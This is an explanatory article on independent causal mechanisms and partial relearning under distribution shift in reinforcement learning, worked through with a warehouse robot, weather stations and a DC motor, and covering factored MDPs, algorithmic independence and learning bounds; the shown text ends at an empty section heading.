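# Independent causal mechanisms and out-of-distribution transfer in reinforcement learning

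## Reinforcement learning, causal models and the argument for partial relearning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting. An agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a power plant controller, takes an action, observes what happens and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many trials it learns to collect more reward. These agents often fail when conditions differ from those of their training, a difference called a distribution shift. One proposed remedy comes from the study of causation. If an environment consists of separate causal mechanisms and a shift alters only some of them, an agent that has learned the mechanisms separately might keep most of its knowledge and relearn only what changed. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) applied this idea to reinforcement learning.

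### The decision problem

The standard description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, earlier history doesn't help to predict the next state and reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor state design among the causes of violations of this assumption.

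A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, one that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the agent's expected return from starting there and following $\pi$, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner.

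For example, a warehouse robot might carry crates down an aisle. Its state has four variables: location, battery charge, load (crate aboard or not) and floor grip (clean or dusty). The charger is at one end of the aisle, and the packing bench is ten cells away. On a clean floor, each forward command moves the robot one cell and uses one percentage point of charge if the robot is empty, or two if it has a crate aboard. The reward is 10 for a delivery, −1 for charging up before a trip and −50 for running out of charge away from the charger. For a single trip, the discount factor can be 1.

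Suppose the robot is at the charger with a crate aboard and 40 per cent charge. The trip out uses 20 percentage points of charge and the trip back uses 10, so the robot can deliver the crate and return with 10 per cent left. Setting out at once has a value of 10 and charging first has a value of 9, so under the optimal policy the robot sets out at once.

Suppose the battery becomes worn and drains twice as fast, so the same trip now takes 60 points of charge. The robot delivers its crate but is stranded at the bench with an empty battery, for a total of 10 − 50 = −40. Charging first is still worth 9. The old policy was the best choice and is now a very bad one, even though the aisle, the crates and the floor have not changed.

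### Learning a policy and learning a model

Methods for learning a policy fall into two families. A model-free method learns a policy or a table of action values directly from experience, without an explicit model of the environment. Q-learning, for example, keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, and after each step moves it a little towards the reward just received plus the highest value in the next state. In the robot's table, the entry for "set out, 40 per cent, crate aboard, clean floor" is 10. That number depends on the battery's drain rate, but also on the length of the aisle, the weight of the crate and the penalty for stranding, and no operation on the table can recover the drain rate from it. With 11 cells, 101 charge levels and two settings each for load and grip, there are 4,444 states, and after the wear the robot has to correct its entries one by one wherever charge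 matters. A neural network in place of the table would spread each correction over similar states, but nothing in the method makes it represent the drain rate separately.

A model-based method learns a world model, which estimates how states change in response to actions, and derives its policy from that model. Murphy distinguishes two ways of doing this. The agent can plan at decision time by simulating candidate sequences of actions, taking the first action of the best one, and then planning again. Or it can plan in the background by generating imaginary experience from the model and training a policy on it. The Dyna algorithm, introduced in 1990, does this with a mixture of imaginary and real data.

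A world model can at least store the drain rate separately, though it does not have to. A single network that predicts the whole next state from the whole current state is also a world model, and its weights may mix information about the battery with everything else as thoroughly as the table did. Partial relearning requires a model with separate parts, and causal models define what those parts should be.

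### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model, as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define it, consists of one assignment for each variable,

$$X_i := f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i),$$

together with a probability distribution over the noise terms $U_i$. The symbol $\mathbf{PA}_i$ stands for the parents of $X_i$, its direct causes. The sign := marks a direction: the right-hand side sets the left, and one cannot solve the equation for a cause and read the result as another causal statement. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its effect gives the causal graph, which researchers usually assume to contain no loops. The function and its noise together fix $P(X_i \mid \mathbf{PA}_i)$, the distribution of the variable given its direct causes, and this is what the word "mechanism" will mean. If the noise terms are independent of one another,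 which rules out hidden common causes, the joint distribution of all the variables is the product of the mechanisms.

The step from here to reinforcement learning is short. Murphy notes that to write a random transition as a fixed function with noisy inputs is already to write a structural equation model. For the robot the transition rule becomes a product of four mechanisms:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = P(\text{location}' \mid \text{location, charge, grip}, a)\; P(\text{charge}' \mid \text{charge, load, location}, a)$$
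$$\times\; P(\text{load}' \mid \text{load, location}, a)\; P(\text{grip}' \mid \text{grip})$$

Charge affects location because a flat battery stops the wheels, and location affects charge because the charger is in one place. The graph still has no loop, because every arrow runs from one time step to the next.

An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments and leaves the rest unchanged. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, while a soft one changes the function or the noise. Both differ from observing a value. A low charge in the robot's log is evidence that it has been hauling crates, but if a technician drains the battery by hand, the low charge is no longer evidence of hauling. Schölkopf and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which open umbrellas are a sign of rain but closing them does not stop the rain.

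Interventions enter reinforcement learning in two places. The first is the agent's own action. When the agent chooses actions based on the state it sees, the transition frequencies in its records estimate the effects of its actions. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how estimates from other people's records can be wrong. Doctors who sense a severe illness that the file does not show may choose aggressive treatment. Because severe illness ends badly more often whatever the treatment, a treatment that helps can look harmful in the data.

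The other place is the shift itself. The worn battery is a soft intervention on the charge mechanism. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, use this interpretation in a theory of planning for agents that see only part of the state. Their example is a delivery rover that leaves a temperate city for a place with different friction, visibility and mechanical stress. Each state variable has its own transition function, and a shift is an intervention on some of the variables, so the planner can reason about which of them have changed.

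Not all shifts are like this. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in the transition dynamics from changes in the starting state, the reward, the observations and the way a device carries out the policy. A worn battery is a change in the dynamics, the type of shift for which the case for partial relearning is easiest to state.

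### The claim of 2021

In a single paragraph on generalisation, Schölkopf and colleagues write that reinforcement learning often needs a prohibitive amount of data and that its agents are often brittle when faced with tiny changes they did not meet in training. Causal models, they argue, may allow an agent to treat its environment as a set of independent mechanisms (roughly, mechanisms that neither influence one another nor carry information about one another), so that after a change in distribution "not all the mechanisms need to be re-learned". They make a similar argument in the paper's introduction, where they say that an agent in a new environment may need to adapt only a few modules of its internal model and should therefore need fewer examples.

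The paragraph contains neither a theorem nor an experiment, so "may" and "should" are the right words. It ends with three open questions: how best to think about generalisation in reinforcement learning, how best to formalise it, and which tasks are most relevant. Until researchers agree on what counts as generalising, and on which tasks, they will have no standard way to measure how much relearning the mechanisms save.

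*CMC-WAM* (2026), a paper on world models, still uses the modularity of mechanisms to explain how systems generalise under shifts. This idea is easy to confuse with a stronger claim. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write that a policy which relies only on causal predictors is inherently robust to shifts, because causal mechanisms stay stable across environments. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar claim for world models, where surface patterns change but the causal structure does not. The stronger claim does not cover the worn battery, because there a causal mechanism has itself changed, so a robot whose model was perfectly causal last week will get stranded at the bench like any other.

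So the robot needs to adapt, which means learning further from data collected in the new conditions. Zero-shot transfer means performing in those conditions with no further training, and evidence about one does not settle the other. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026), for instance, trains models on data from three kinds of robot arm, freezes them, and measures how well they predict up to 20 steps ahead on two other kinds. This can test whether the learned dynamics carry over, but not whether an agent could repair one faulty mechanism with little new data.

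### The six premises

Six premises lead to the conclusion that, after a shift, the agent can reach a good policy with less new data than it would need to relearn everything.

1. The dynamics divide into mechanisms that can change separately. The battery can wear out while the wheels, the crates and the floor go on behaving as before. If low voltage from a worn battery also weakened the motors at every charge level, the four-way division above would be wrong, or would lack a variable.

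2. The shift changes few of them. Here it changes one in four. Schölkopf and colleagues put forward as a hypothesis that small shifts are usually like this. A move to another warehouse, with another floor and heavier crates, might not be.

3. The agent's model has the right variables and the same division, and the agent can tell which mechanism changed. A robot with a charge meter gets one of its variables for nothing; a robot with only a camera has to find "charge" somewhere in the pixels, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen explain that data from a single unchanging setting do not in general suffice to recover such variables. Locating the change is a further task. Suppose that the battery is sound but the tyres are worn, and every second forward command slips. The trip to the bench then takes 20 commands and 40 points of charge, exactly what it takes with the worn battery. A robot that compares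 only its charge before and after the trip cannot distinguish the two, whereas one that records charge per command can (two points against four). Ceriscioli and Mohan have the agent keep a joint probability over states and possible shifts and update it with every observation, but their agent starts with the causal structure and a set of candidate shifts in hand.

4. The unchanged mechanisms were learned well enough for the inputs they now meet. Add a detail to the example: below 10 per cent charge the motors have always been weak, and some forward commands fail. In training the robot never set out with less than 40 per cent, so it never saw this. With the worn battery it sets out at 65, expects to come home with 5, and spends the last cells in a range where its model of location is guesswork. The location mechanism is the same as ever, but the shift in the battery has sent it new inputs.

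5. Relearning a few mechanisms takes less data than relearning all. With an exact meter, one command with a crate and one without would give the robot both new drain rates, while the whole model would take many trips. The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, however. A learner that is free to adjust everything may leave the correct parts of its model alone, simply because their predictions are already right, and then the saving could be small.

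6. A corrected model yields a good policy. Ceriscioli and Mohan show that once the shift is known, the agent can put the new transition functions in place of the old ones and has an ordinary planning problem. Known exactly, that is. Suppose the robot estimates that the drain has gone up by a factor of 1.9 when the true factor is 2. It then expects the trip to take 57 points, sets out with 58, and stops one cell short of the charger. An error of 5 per cent in a single mechanism has turned a value of 9 into −40. Murphy reports a theorem that limits such losses if the model is accurate along the path that the policy actually takes and no other policy does much better inside the model. The limit also depends on how far the best policy's path in the model departs from its path in the real environment.

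Two of the premises, that the dynamics divide into parts and that a shift changes only a few of them, are about the warehouse, and a better learning algorithm cannot make them true. An agent could acquire the right variables and well-learned mechanisms through better methods or more varied training. The last two premises have different consequences if they fail. If relearning a part takes at least as much data as relearning the whole, the robot still ends with a good policy but saves no data. If a nearly correct model can yield a bad policy, the robot may save a great deal of data and still get stranded. Schölkopf and colleagues argue at length that the dynamics divide into mechanisms and that shifts are sparse, and they call the discovery of the variables a central problem for AI. In their paragraph on reinforcement learning, they do not discuss whether the old mechanisms will receive new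 inputs or how a repaired model becomes a good policy.

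## What makes mechanisms independent

Partial relearning is safe only if the parts an agent keeps are still correct after the change. Schölkopf and colleagues state the condition for this in the independent causal mechanisms (ICM) principle, under which a system's variables come from autonomous modules, called mechanisms, that "do not inform or influence each other".

Independence requires both that changing one mechanism does not influence the others and that knowing some of the mechanisms gives no information about another. Mechanisms can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Suppose a manufacturer fits larger batteries to warehouse robots with stronger motors. A technician can swap either part without changing the other, but anyone who knows how slowly a robot's battery drains can make a good guess about its motor.

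### Altitude and temperature

The standard example uses weather stations, which record altitude $A$ and average annual temperature $T$. Altitude affects temperature through much the same physics in Austria and Switzerland, but the two countries differ in how many of their stations are high up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of low stations and 80 per cent of high stations are cold in both Austria and Switzerland. If 30 per cent of Austrian stations are high, then 31 per cent of all Austrian stations are cold, and 77 per cent of the cold ones are high (0.24 / 0.31). If 60 per cent of Swiss stations are high, then 52 per cent of all Swiss stations are cold, and 92 per cent of the cold ones are high. The causal factorisation $P(A)\,P(T \mid A)$ and the entangled factorisation $P(T)\,P(A \mid T)$ describe the Austrian data equally well. But an analyst who moves from Austria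 to Switzerland has to re-estimate only $P(A)$ in the causal factorisation, compared with both factors in the entangled one.

Schölkopf and colleagues call $P(T \mid A)$ "(close to) invariant". The qualification is needed because latitude, which the model omits, also affects temperature, so the same $P(T \mid A)$ would not hold in Ecuador.

### Three other kinds of independence

Altitude and temperature are strongly dependent, although the process that spreads weather stations over a country has little to do with the process that cools mountain air. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give an extreme case, in which $X$ is pure noise and $Y := f(X)$ for an increasing function $f$, so that $X$ determines $Y$ completely. Suppose $X$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and $f$ linearly maps the lower half of that range onto the bottom quarter and the upper half onto the rest. The distribution of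 $X$ then contains no information about where $f$ is steep. But the density of $Y$ is 2 in the bottom quarter and 2/3 above it, which is exactly the slope of the inverse function. If $Y$ were the cause, this match between its distribution and the mechanism would have to be a coincidence, so the mechanisms are independent only in the causal direction.

Independent noise terms are a weaker condition than independent mechanisms. Two thermometers can have unrelated random errors but share a calibration mistake because the same factory printed both scales. Their functions are then dependent even though their noise terms are independent. Schölkopf and colleagues treat independent noise terms as a special case of the ICM principle.

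Machine learning researchers also look for "disentangled" features, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that the field sometimes loosely equates disentanglement with statistical independence. A learner restricted to statistically independent features could not have altitude and temperature as separate features, because they are correlated. In the causal sense, a factorisation is disentangled if its factors are the mechanisms, even if the variables are correlated.

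### Independence as incompressibility

It is hard to say in terms of probability what it means for one mechanism to be informative about another. A robot has one drain rule and one wheel rule, and a correlation needs many draws. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, therefore measured information by length of description. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(s)$ of a string of bits $s$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal computer. The information that two strings share is

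$$I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x, y),$$

up to a constant that does not depend on the strings. If one writes two mechanisms down as strings, they are independent when this quantity is about zero, so that compressing them together saves nothing over compressing them apart. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017) adds a useful intuition: if two mechanisms were closely related, one could imitate the first by running the second and applying a simple correction.

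Janzing and Schölkopf accept a causal graph only if concatenating the shortest descriptions of its mechanisms gives the shortest description of the joint distribution. In a version of their main example, the robot carries a crate half of the time. Its motor current follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 amps, centred on 4 amps with a crate and 2 amps without. In the causal direction, from crate to current, the first mechanism is a fair coin, which takes almost no space to describe. The second needs three numbers: the midpoint (3), the shift either way (1) and the standard deviation (0.5). At 20 bits a number, the total is 60 bits.

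Now take the current as the cause. Its distribution has two humps and needs the same three numbers. The probability of a crate, given a current of $y$ amps, is an S-shaped curve,

$$P(\text{crate} \mid y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \tanh 4(y - 3)\bigr),$$

which needs a midpoint and a steepness, or another 40 bits. But the midpoint is the same 3 as before, and the steepness is the shift divided by the square of the width. Separate descriptions take 100 bits and a joint description takes 60, so the two supposed mechanisms share 40 bits, and Janzing and Schölkopf reject the graph. They can do so without looking at the alternative. If every possible graph fails in this way, they infer that something else is going on, such as a hidden common cause, biased selection of the data or a causal loop.

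*Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law* (2015) extends the same reasoning to physics, applying it to a system's starting state and the law by which it evolves. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with an orderly beam of light that strikes an object. The beam contains information about the object only after it scatters. If starting state and law are independent, the complexity of the state cannot fall over time, which amounts to the second law of thermodynamics.

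In reinforcement learning, the independence principle has to hold between different rules, such as the robot's drain rule and its wheel rule, not between the same rule at different steps. A Markov decision process applies the same transition rule at every step. Janzing and Schölkopf observe that independence "fails spectacularly" in a series of this kind if each step counts as a separate mechanism, because the mechanisms are then identical. For the principle applied between different rules, *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) derives a lemma that, given a variable's direct causes and its own mechanism, neither the other mechanisms nor the earlier variables help to compress its value any further. For example, someone who knows the drain rule and its inputs can't predict the next charge any better by also knowing the wheel rule.

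No algorithm can compute $K$. To find out whether a string has a program shorter than 500 bits, someone would have to run every shorter program and see what it prints, but some programs run forever, and no general procedure can pick those out in advance. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) notes that this is the halting problem, and recommends stand-ins such as lossless compression, which gives an upper limit on $K$, and the minimum description length principle, which measures length within a restricted class of models.

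The stand-ins do not reliably measure shared information, which is a difference between complexities. Upper limits on all three terms do not limit that difference. Janzing and Schölkopf give an example from cryptography. A text and its encrypted version share a great deal of information, but if the cipher is good, no efficient method will find it without the key. Two mechanisms may therefore be dependent even if a compressor finds no saving. Janzing and Schölkopf also leave open how much sharing counts as dependence in a real case, and compare the choice to setting the cut-off in a statistical test.

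### Independence across many environments

*Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of the principle in ordinary statistics. It replaces the usual assumption that data points are independent draws from a single fixed distribution with the weaker assumption that they are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, use two urns to explain the difference between exchangeable and independent draws. Someone secretly picks an urn by tossing a coin, then draws balls from it, putting each one back. If 90% of the balls in one urn are black and 10% in the other, the first ball is black with probability 0.5. After one black ball, the probability that the next is black rises to 0.82, because the first draw was evidence about which urn was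 picked. The draws are therefore exchangeable but not independent. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no variables has this form, with draws that are independent given a hidden parameter.

Guo and colleagues extend the theorem to pairs $(X_n, Y_n)$. They add one condition,

$$(Y_1, \dots, Y_n) \perp X_{n+1} \mid (X_1, \dots, X_n),$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". If it holds for every $n$, there are two hidden parameters, $\theta$ and $\psi$, such that

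$$P(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_N, y_N) = \iint \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x_n, \psi)\, p(x_n \mid \theta)\, d\mu(\theta)\, d\nu(\psi).$$

The parameter $\theta$ governs the cause and $\psi$ governs the mechanism from cause to effect. The integral has a separate weighting for each, so the two parameters are statistically independent. This is what "knowing one mechanism tells nothing about the other" means formally. Across hospitals, for example, how common a symptom is does not predict how doctors diagnose it. The parameters differ from noise terms, as *Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out. Fixing all the noise in a structural causal model fixes the value of every variable, whereas fixing $\theta$ and $\psi$ fixes only the distributions from which the values come.

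The weather stations illustrate the added condition. Suppose two stations are drawn from the same country, which is Austria or Switzerland with equal probability. If the first station is high, it is cold with probability 0.8, regardless of the second station's altitude. But if the first station is cold, the probability that it is high is 0.88 when the second is also cold and 0.85 when the second is warm, because a warm station makes Austria more likely. The condition therefore holds in the causal direction, from altitude to temperature, but not in reverse. With data from only one country, this asymmetry disappears and both directions fit equally well.

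A gap of three percentage points takes a lot of data to detect. In simulations with two variables, Guo and colleagues drew two samples from each environment, and the proportion of correct causal directions rose to 100 per cent as they increased the number of environments from 100 to 4,000. They generated 10,000 environments for graphs with three variables and 100,000 for graphs with four. The original result assumed that both the cause and the mechanism vary between environments. In *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved that for two variables only one of them needs to vary, as in the weather example, where only the altitudes vary.

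Brogueira and Figueiredo point out that nobody can test the condition within a single exchangeable sequence, because such a sequence contains only one draw of each hidden parameter. A robot that has only operated in one warehouse with one battery therefore has no statistical evidence that its mechanisms are independent, however many trips it has logged.

### Autonomy, invariance and modularity

The influence half of the principle is much older than the information half. According to the history by Schölkopf and colleagues, the economist Trygve Haavelmo assumed in 1944 that changing one structural assignment leaves the others invariant. Kevin Hoover, a methodologist of economics, credits Herbert Simon with turning this into a criterion that the true causal order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. John Aldrich, who traced these ideas through economics, thought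 the most basic question about any relation was how autonomous it is. Judea Pearl argued that a mechanism stays the same when outside influences act on the others, and that causal discovery may work best in long studies "under slightly varying conditions", which destroy accidental independencies and preserve structural ones. The many environments of Guo and colleagues serve the same purpose.

Philosophers use the term modularity for the influence half of independence, the idea that one causal relation can be changed without changing the others. In *Modularity*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright lists Hoover, Pearl, James Woodward, Daniel Hausman and possibly Simon among those who regard modularity, or something close to it, as a universal characteristic of causal systems. She argues that causality can exist without it, and her full title includes the claim that modularity "generally does"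 fail. In her view, many real systems don't let us change one causal relation without changing others, because the same parts support several relations.

The best-known defence of the causal Markov condition is Hausman and Woodward's *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999). Under this condition, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects, given its direct causes. This is equivalent to writing the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms. Hausman and Woodward argue that anyone who thinks of causes as ways to manipulate effects is already committed to the condition. If a variable's direct causes are held fixed, its remaining variation comes from its own noise and acts like a small intervention on that variable alone. In a modular system, such an intervention disturbs only the variable's effects, so the variable cannot vary together with anything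 else. Their *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004) adds that a violation would also mean correlations that arise spontaneously, which people who manipulate causes do not expect.

In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward acknowledged that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their proof, and they rebuilt its central argument. In *From metaphysics to method* (2007), Cartwright still held that the argument was invalid and that its premise was only that a relation which passes a certain test for causation is causal. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) also finds the argument invalid and its conclusion weaker than claimed. It attributes part of the problem to "arrow-breaking" interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. A reformulated version of modularity would make the argument valid, but according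 to the paper, the result would probably offer little new insight.

Partial relearning requires only that the robot's own mechanisms be separable under the changes it will actually meet, not that all causal mechanisms be separable. Cartwright's objection still matters because it means that separability has to be checked for each system and can't be inferred from the concept of causation.

### Two mechanisms with one constant

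An electric motor makes a good test. In a simple direct-current motor the turning force, or torque, is proportional to the current. The spinning coil also generates a voltage, proportional to its speed, that opposes the supply. In standard units the same constant $k$, which depends on the magnets and the winding, appears in both rules:

$$\text{current} := \frac{V - k \cdot \text{speed}}{R}, \qquad \text{torque} := k \cdot \text{current}.$$

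With a supply $V$ of 24 volts, a resistance $R$ of 1 ohm, $k = 0.1$ and a speed of 200 radians per second, the current is 4 amps and the torque is 0.4 newton-metres. If heat weakens the magnets and $k$ falls to 0.08, the current at the same speed rises to 8 amps and the torque to 0.64 newton-metres. A robot that detected the change in current and relearned only the first rule would predict a torque of 0.8 newton-metres, which is 25 per cent too high.

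Cartwright's objection concerns cases like this one, since no change to the magnets can alter one rule without altering the other. Hausman and Woodward defend modularity under arrow-breaking interventions, and the motor is modular in that sense. If an engineer clamps the shaft to an external machine that sets the torque directly, the current rule still holds at any given speed. But weakened magnets leave the arrow in place and change the rule by which the cause acts, as a worn battery does, so the defence does not cover them. Other changes to the same motor are local. A corroded connector, for example, raises $R$, which appears only in the first rule.

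The information half of independence fails too. If $k$ takes 20 bits to describe, describing the two rules together saves 20 bits, because $k$ has to be written only once. When the same complex rule appears in two places, Janzing and Schölkopf infer a further causal link that explains the similarity, and here the magnets are that link. If $k$ becomes a separate variable, with one arrow to the current and another to the torque, the two rules no longer share any information, and the heat changes only $k$ and neither rule.

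Not every shared constant needs this treatment. The strength of gravity affects both how hard the robot must work on a ramp and how fast a dropped crate lands. Janzing and Schölkopf define independence relative to background information. Two unrelated people have very similar genomes, but the similarity is not evidence of a family tie once we know that both are human. Similarly, two mechanisms that share only the strength of gravity are independent if that strength is part of the background information. They are also independent in the statistical sense, because a constant that is the same in every environment cannot produce a correlation across environments. Both conclusions hold on Earth, but on the Moon the two mechanisms would change together, and no amount of data from warehouses on Earth could have revealed the link.

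A shared constant can even reduce relearning. A robot that represents $k$ as a single variable has to learn its new value only once, instead of once for each rule. It can then work out the new torque rule from its ammeter readings, without measuring torque.

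## How an environment divides into mechanisms

No general argument guarantees that mechanisms are separable, so anyone who wants to relearn only part of a model has to look at how the particular environment divides. The standard formal description is the factored MDP. Its state is a list of variables $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, and its transition rule is a product,

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(s'_i \mid s_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}, a),$$

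where $s_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}$ stands for the parents of variable $i$, the present variables that directly affect its next value. In 1999 Kearns and Koller, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, gave the example of a robot whose next location depends on its position, velocity and orientation, but not on what it is carrying or how much paper is in the printer.

The warehouse robot's four-way product has the same form. A factored model is useful if each variable has few parents, but it is correct only if each chance event within a step affects a single variable. A wheel slip that both keeps the robot in place and wastes charge would make the product wrong, even if every variable had the right parents.

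*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists the transition rule, the reward function and the distribution over starting states as parts of an MDP that can change. For an agent that sees only part of the state, it adds an observation function, which turns the true state into what the agent sees. All of these count as mechanisms. If the manager cuts the reward for a delivery, the night shift parks the robot at the bench, or dust settles on the camera lens, the drain rule stays the same.

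The reward can divide further. Kearns and Koller treat it as a sum of local rewards, such as one for keeping away from walls and one for keeping the printer stocked. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) studies tasks whose reward depends on what the agent did earlier. Its algorithm, QR-Max, tracks progress through the task with a small automaton, which it learns separately from the physical transitions, so it does not have to estimate the transitions again for every stage.

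### Counting parameters

Suppose each of the robot's four variables has ten possible values and the robot has five actions. An undivided transition table then has 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 rows, one for each combination of state and action. Each row contains 10,000 probabilities that add up to 1, so 9,999 are free, and the whole table has 499,950,000 free parameters.

Now suppose that each variable depends only on itself, one other variable and the action. Each mechanism has 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 rows with 9 free parameters each, or 4,500 in total, and all four have 18,000. The worn battery affects only the 4,500 in the charge mechanism. (This is a simplification, since the charge rule given earlier had three parents. Each extra parent multiplies the size of a mechanism by ten, so that rule would need 45,000.)

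| Model | Free parameters | Of these, in the part that contains the battery |
|---|---|---|
| One undivided table | 499,950,000 | 499,950,000 |
| Four mechanisms, each with all four variables as parents | 1,800,000 | 450,000 |
| Four mechanisms, each with two parents | 18,000 | 4,500 |

The middle row shows that simply writing the transition as a product makes the model 278 times smaller. Limiting each variable to two parents makes it another 100 times smaller. Keeping the three sound mechanisms after the battery wears out saves only another factor of four. So most of the benefit of dividing the model comes when the robot first learns its job.

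### What theory says about learning factored MDPs

Kearns and Koller proved that an agent can exploit this structure. Their algorithm counts its visits to each row of each small table and treats a row as known after enough visits. It can then make predictions in states it has never visited. If battery drain depends only on charge and load, a robot that has learned the rule near the charger can also apply it at the bench.

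The algorithm then plans with a model in which any unknown transition sends the affected variable to an extra value that it never leaves. Kearns and Koller show that either a nearly optimal policy exists that keeps to known transitions, or some policy has a fair chance of soon reaching an unknown one. The agent can therefore always collect reward or learn something. The number of actions it needs is polynomial in the number of table entries, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of states. But the agent must be given the graph and a method for approximate planning.

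Later work sharpened this result in terms of regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with an optimal policy. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, note that any algorithm designed for all MDPs will have regret of at least order $\sqrt{SAT}$ on some of them, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of steps. For a factored MDP with a known graph, they proved bounds that grow with the sizes of the small tables instead. Tian, Qian and Sra (2020), in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, tightened these bounds and showed that no algorithm can do substantially better for a rich class of graphs.

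Osband and Van Roy's example is a production line in which each machine affects only its direct neighbours over one time step. With ten machines of five states each, the line has almost ten million states, but the table for a machine in the middle needs only 125 rows. Over two steps, a machine's neighbours' neighbours also affect it, so an agent that records the line less often has to learn a denser graph.

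The saving in data is much smaller than the saving in parameters. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) proves that the number of samples needed to learn an undivided MDP grows in proportion to $SA$, the number of rows, apart from a logarithmic factor. To choose actions, the agent needs only a good estimate of the average value of the next state, not of all 9,999 free probabilities in a row. For factored MDPs, *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the best earlier guarantees, the number of samples grows with the total number of rows in the small tables. For the robot, this means 2,000 rows instead of 50,000, a 25-fold saving, compared with almost 28,000-fold for parameters. With eight variables instead of four, it would be 4,000 rows instead of 500 million.

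In favourable cases, Lu and colleagues reduce the data requirement further, from the sum of the tables' sizes to the size of the largest one. Their method uses each sample for several mechanisms at once, which it can do when the mechanisms share no inputs or when one mechanism's inputs include all of another's. If an agent can learn all its mechanisms with about as much data as the largest one needs, it saves less data by relearning only some of them and keeping the rest.

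*Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) uses elimination to find the graph when the agent does not know it. Suppose again that drain depends on load but not on floor grip. Among steps with the same charge and load, the next charge follows the same distribution on clean and dusty floors, so {charge, load} remains a candidate set of parents. Among steps with the same charge and grip, the next charge still varies with load, so the algorithm rules out {charge, grip}.

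In the worst case, Rosenberg and Mansour's guarantee is weaker than one for a known graph by a factor that would be about 300 for the robot. In their experiment, however, the algorithm's regret was similar to that of an algorithm given the graph. The experiment simulated a ring of four servers, where a failed server makes its neighbours more likely to fail. They also proved that regret must grow exponentially with the number of parents, even if the agent knows the graph. Each additional ten-valued parent multiplies the unavoidable regret by about three.

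Osband and Van Roy point out that finding the best policy can take exponentially long even when a factored MDP has a short description, because values do not generally divide the way transitions do. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* gives an algorithm that avoids this problem, but only for environments whose values are a weighted sum of suitable local functions.

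### When the division is only approximate

Exact products are rare, and Lu and colleagues study what happens if an agent uses one anyway. Their example is a wind farm with a storage battery. The state consists of wind power $w$, electricity price $p$ and stored charge $c$, and the action is how much to charge or discharge. They approximate the transition rule as

$$\widehat{P}(s' \mid s, a) = P(w' \mid w)\; P(p' \mid p)\; P(c' \mid c, a).$$

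This ignores the weak influence of wind power on the price. They split the error of such a model into two parts, one from ignoring weak parents, as here, and the other from ignoring correlations between variables that change together, as in the wheel slip.

If $\Delta$ is the largest resulting error in any transition probability, the error in the learned values is at most

$$\epsilon + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,$$

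leaving aside errors in the reward. More data reduces $\epsilon$ but not the other term. With a discount factor of 0.99, a $\Delta$ of 0.001 adds up to 9.9 to the error, on a scale where the highest possible value is 100. A small mistake in the division can therefore be tolerable for an agent that looks a few steps ahead and costly for one that plans over hundreds.

### Objects that interact only on contact

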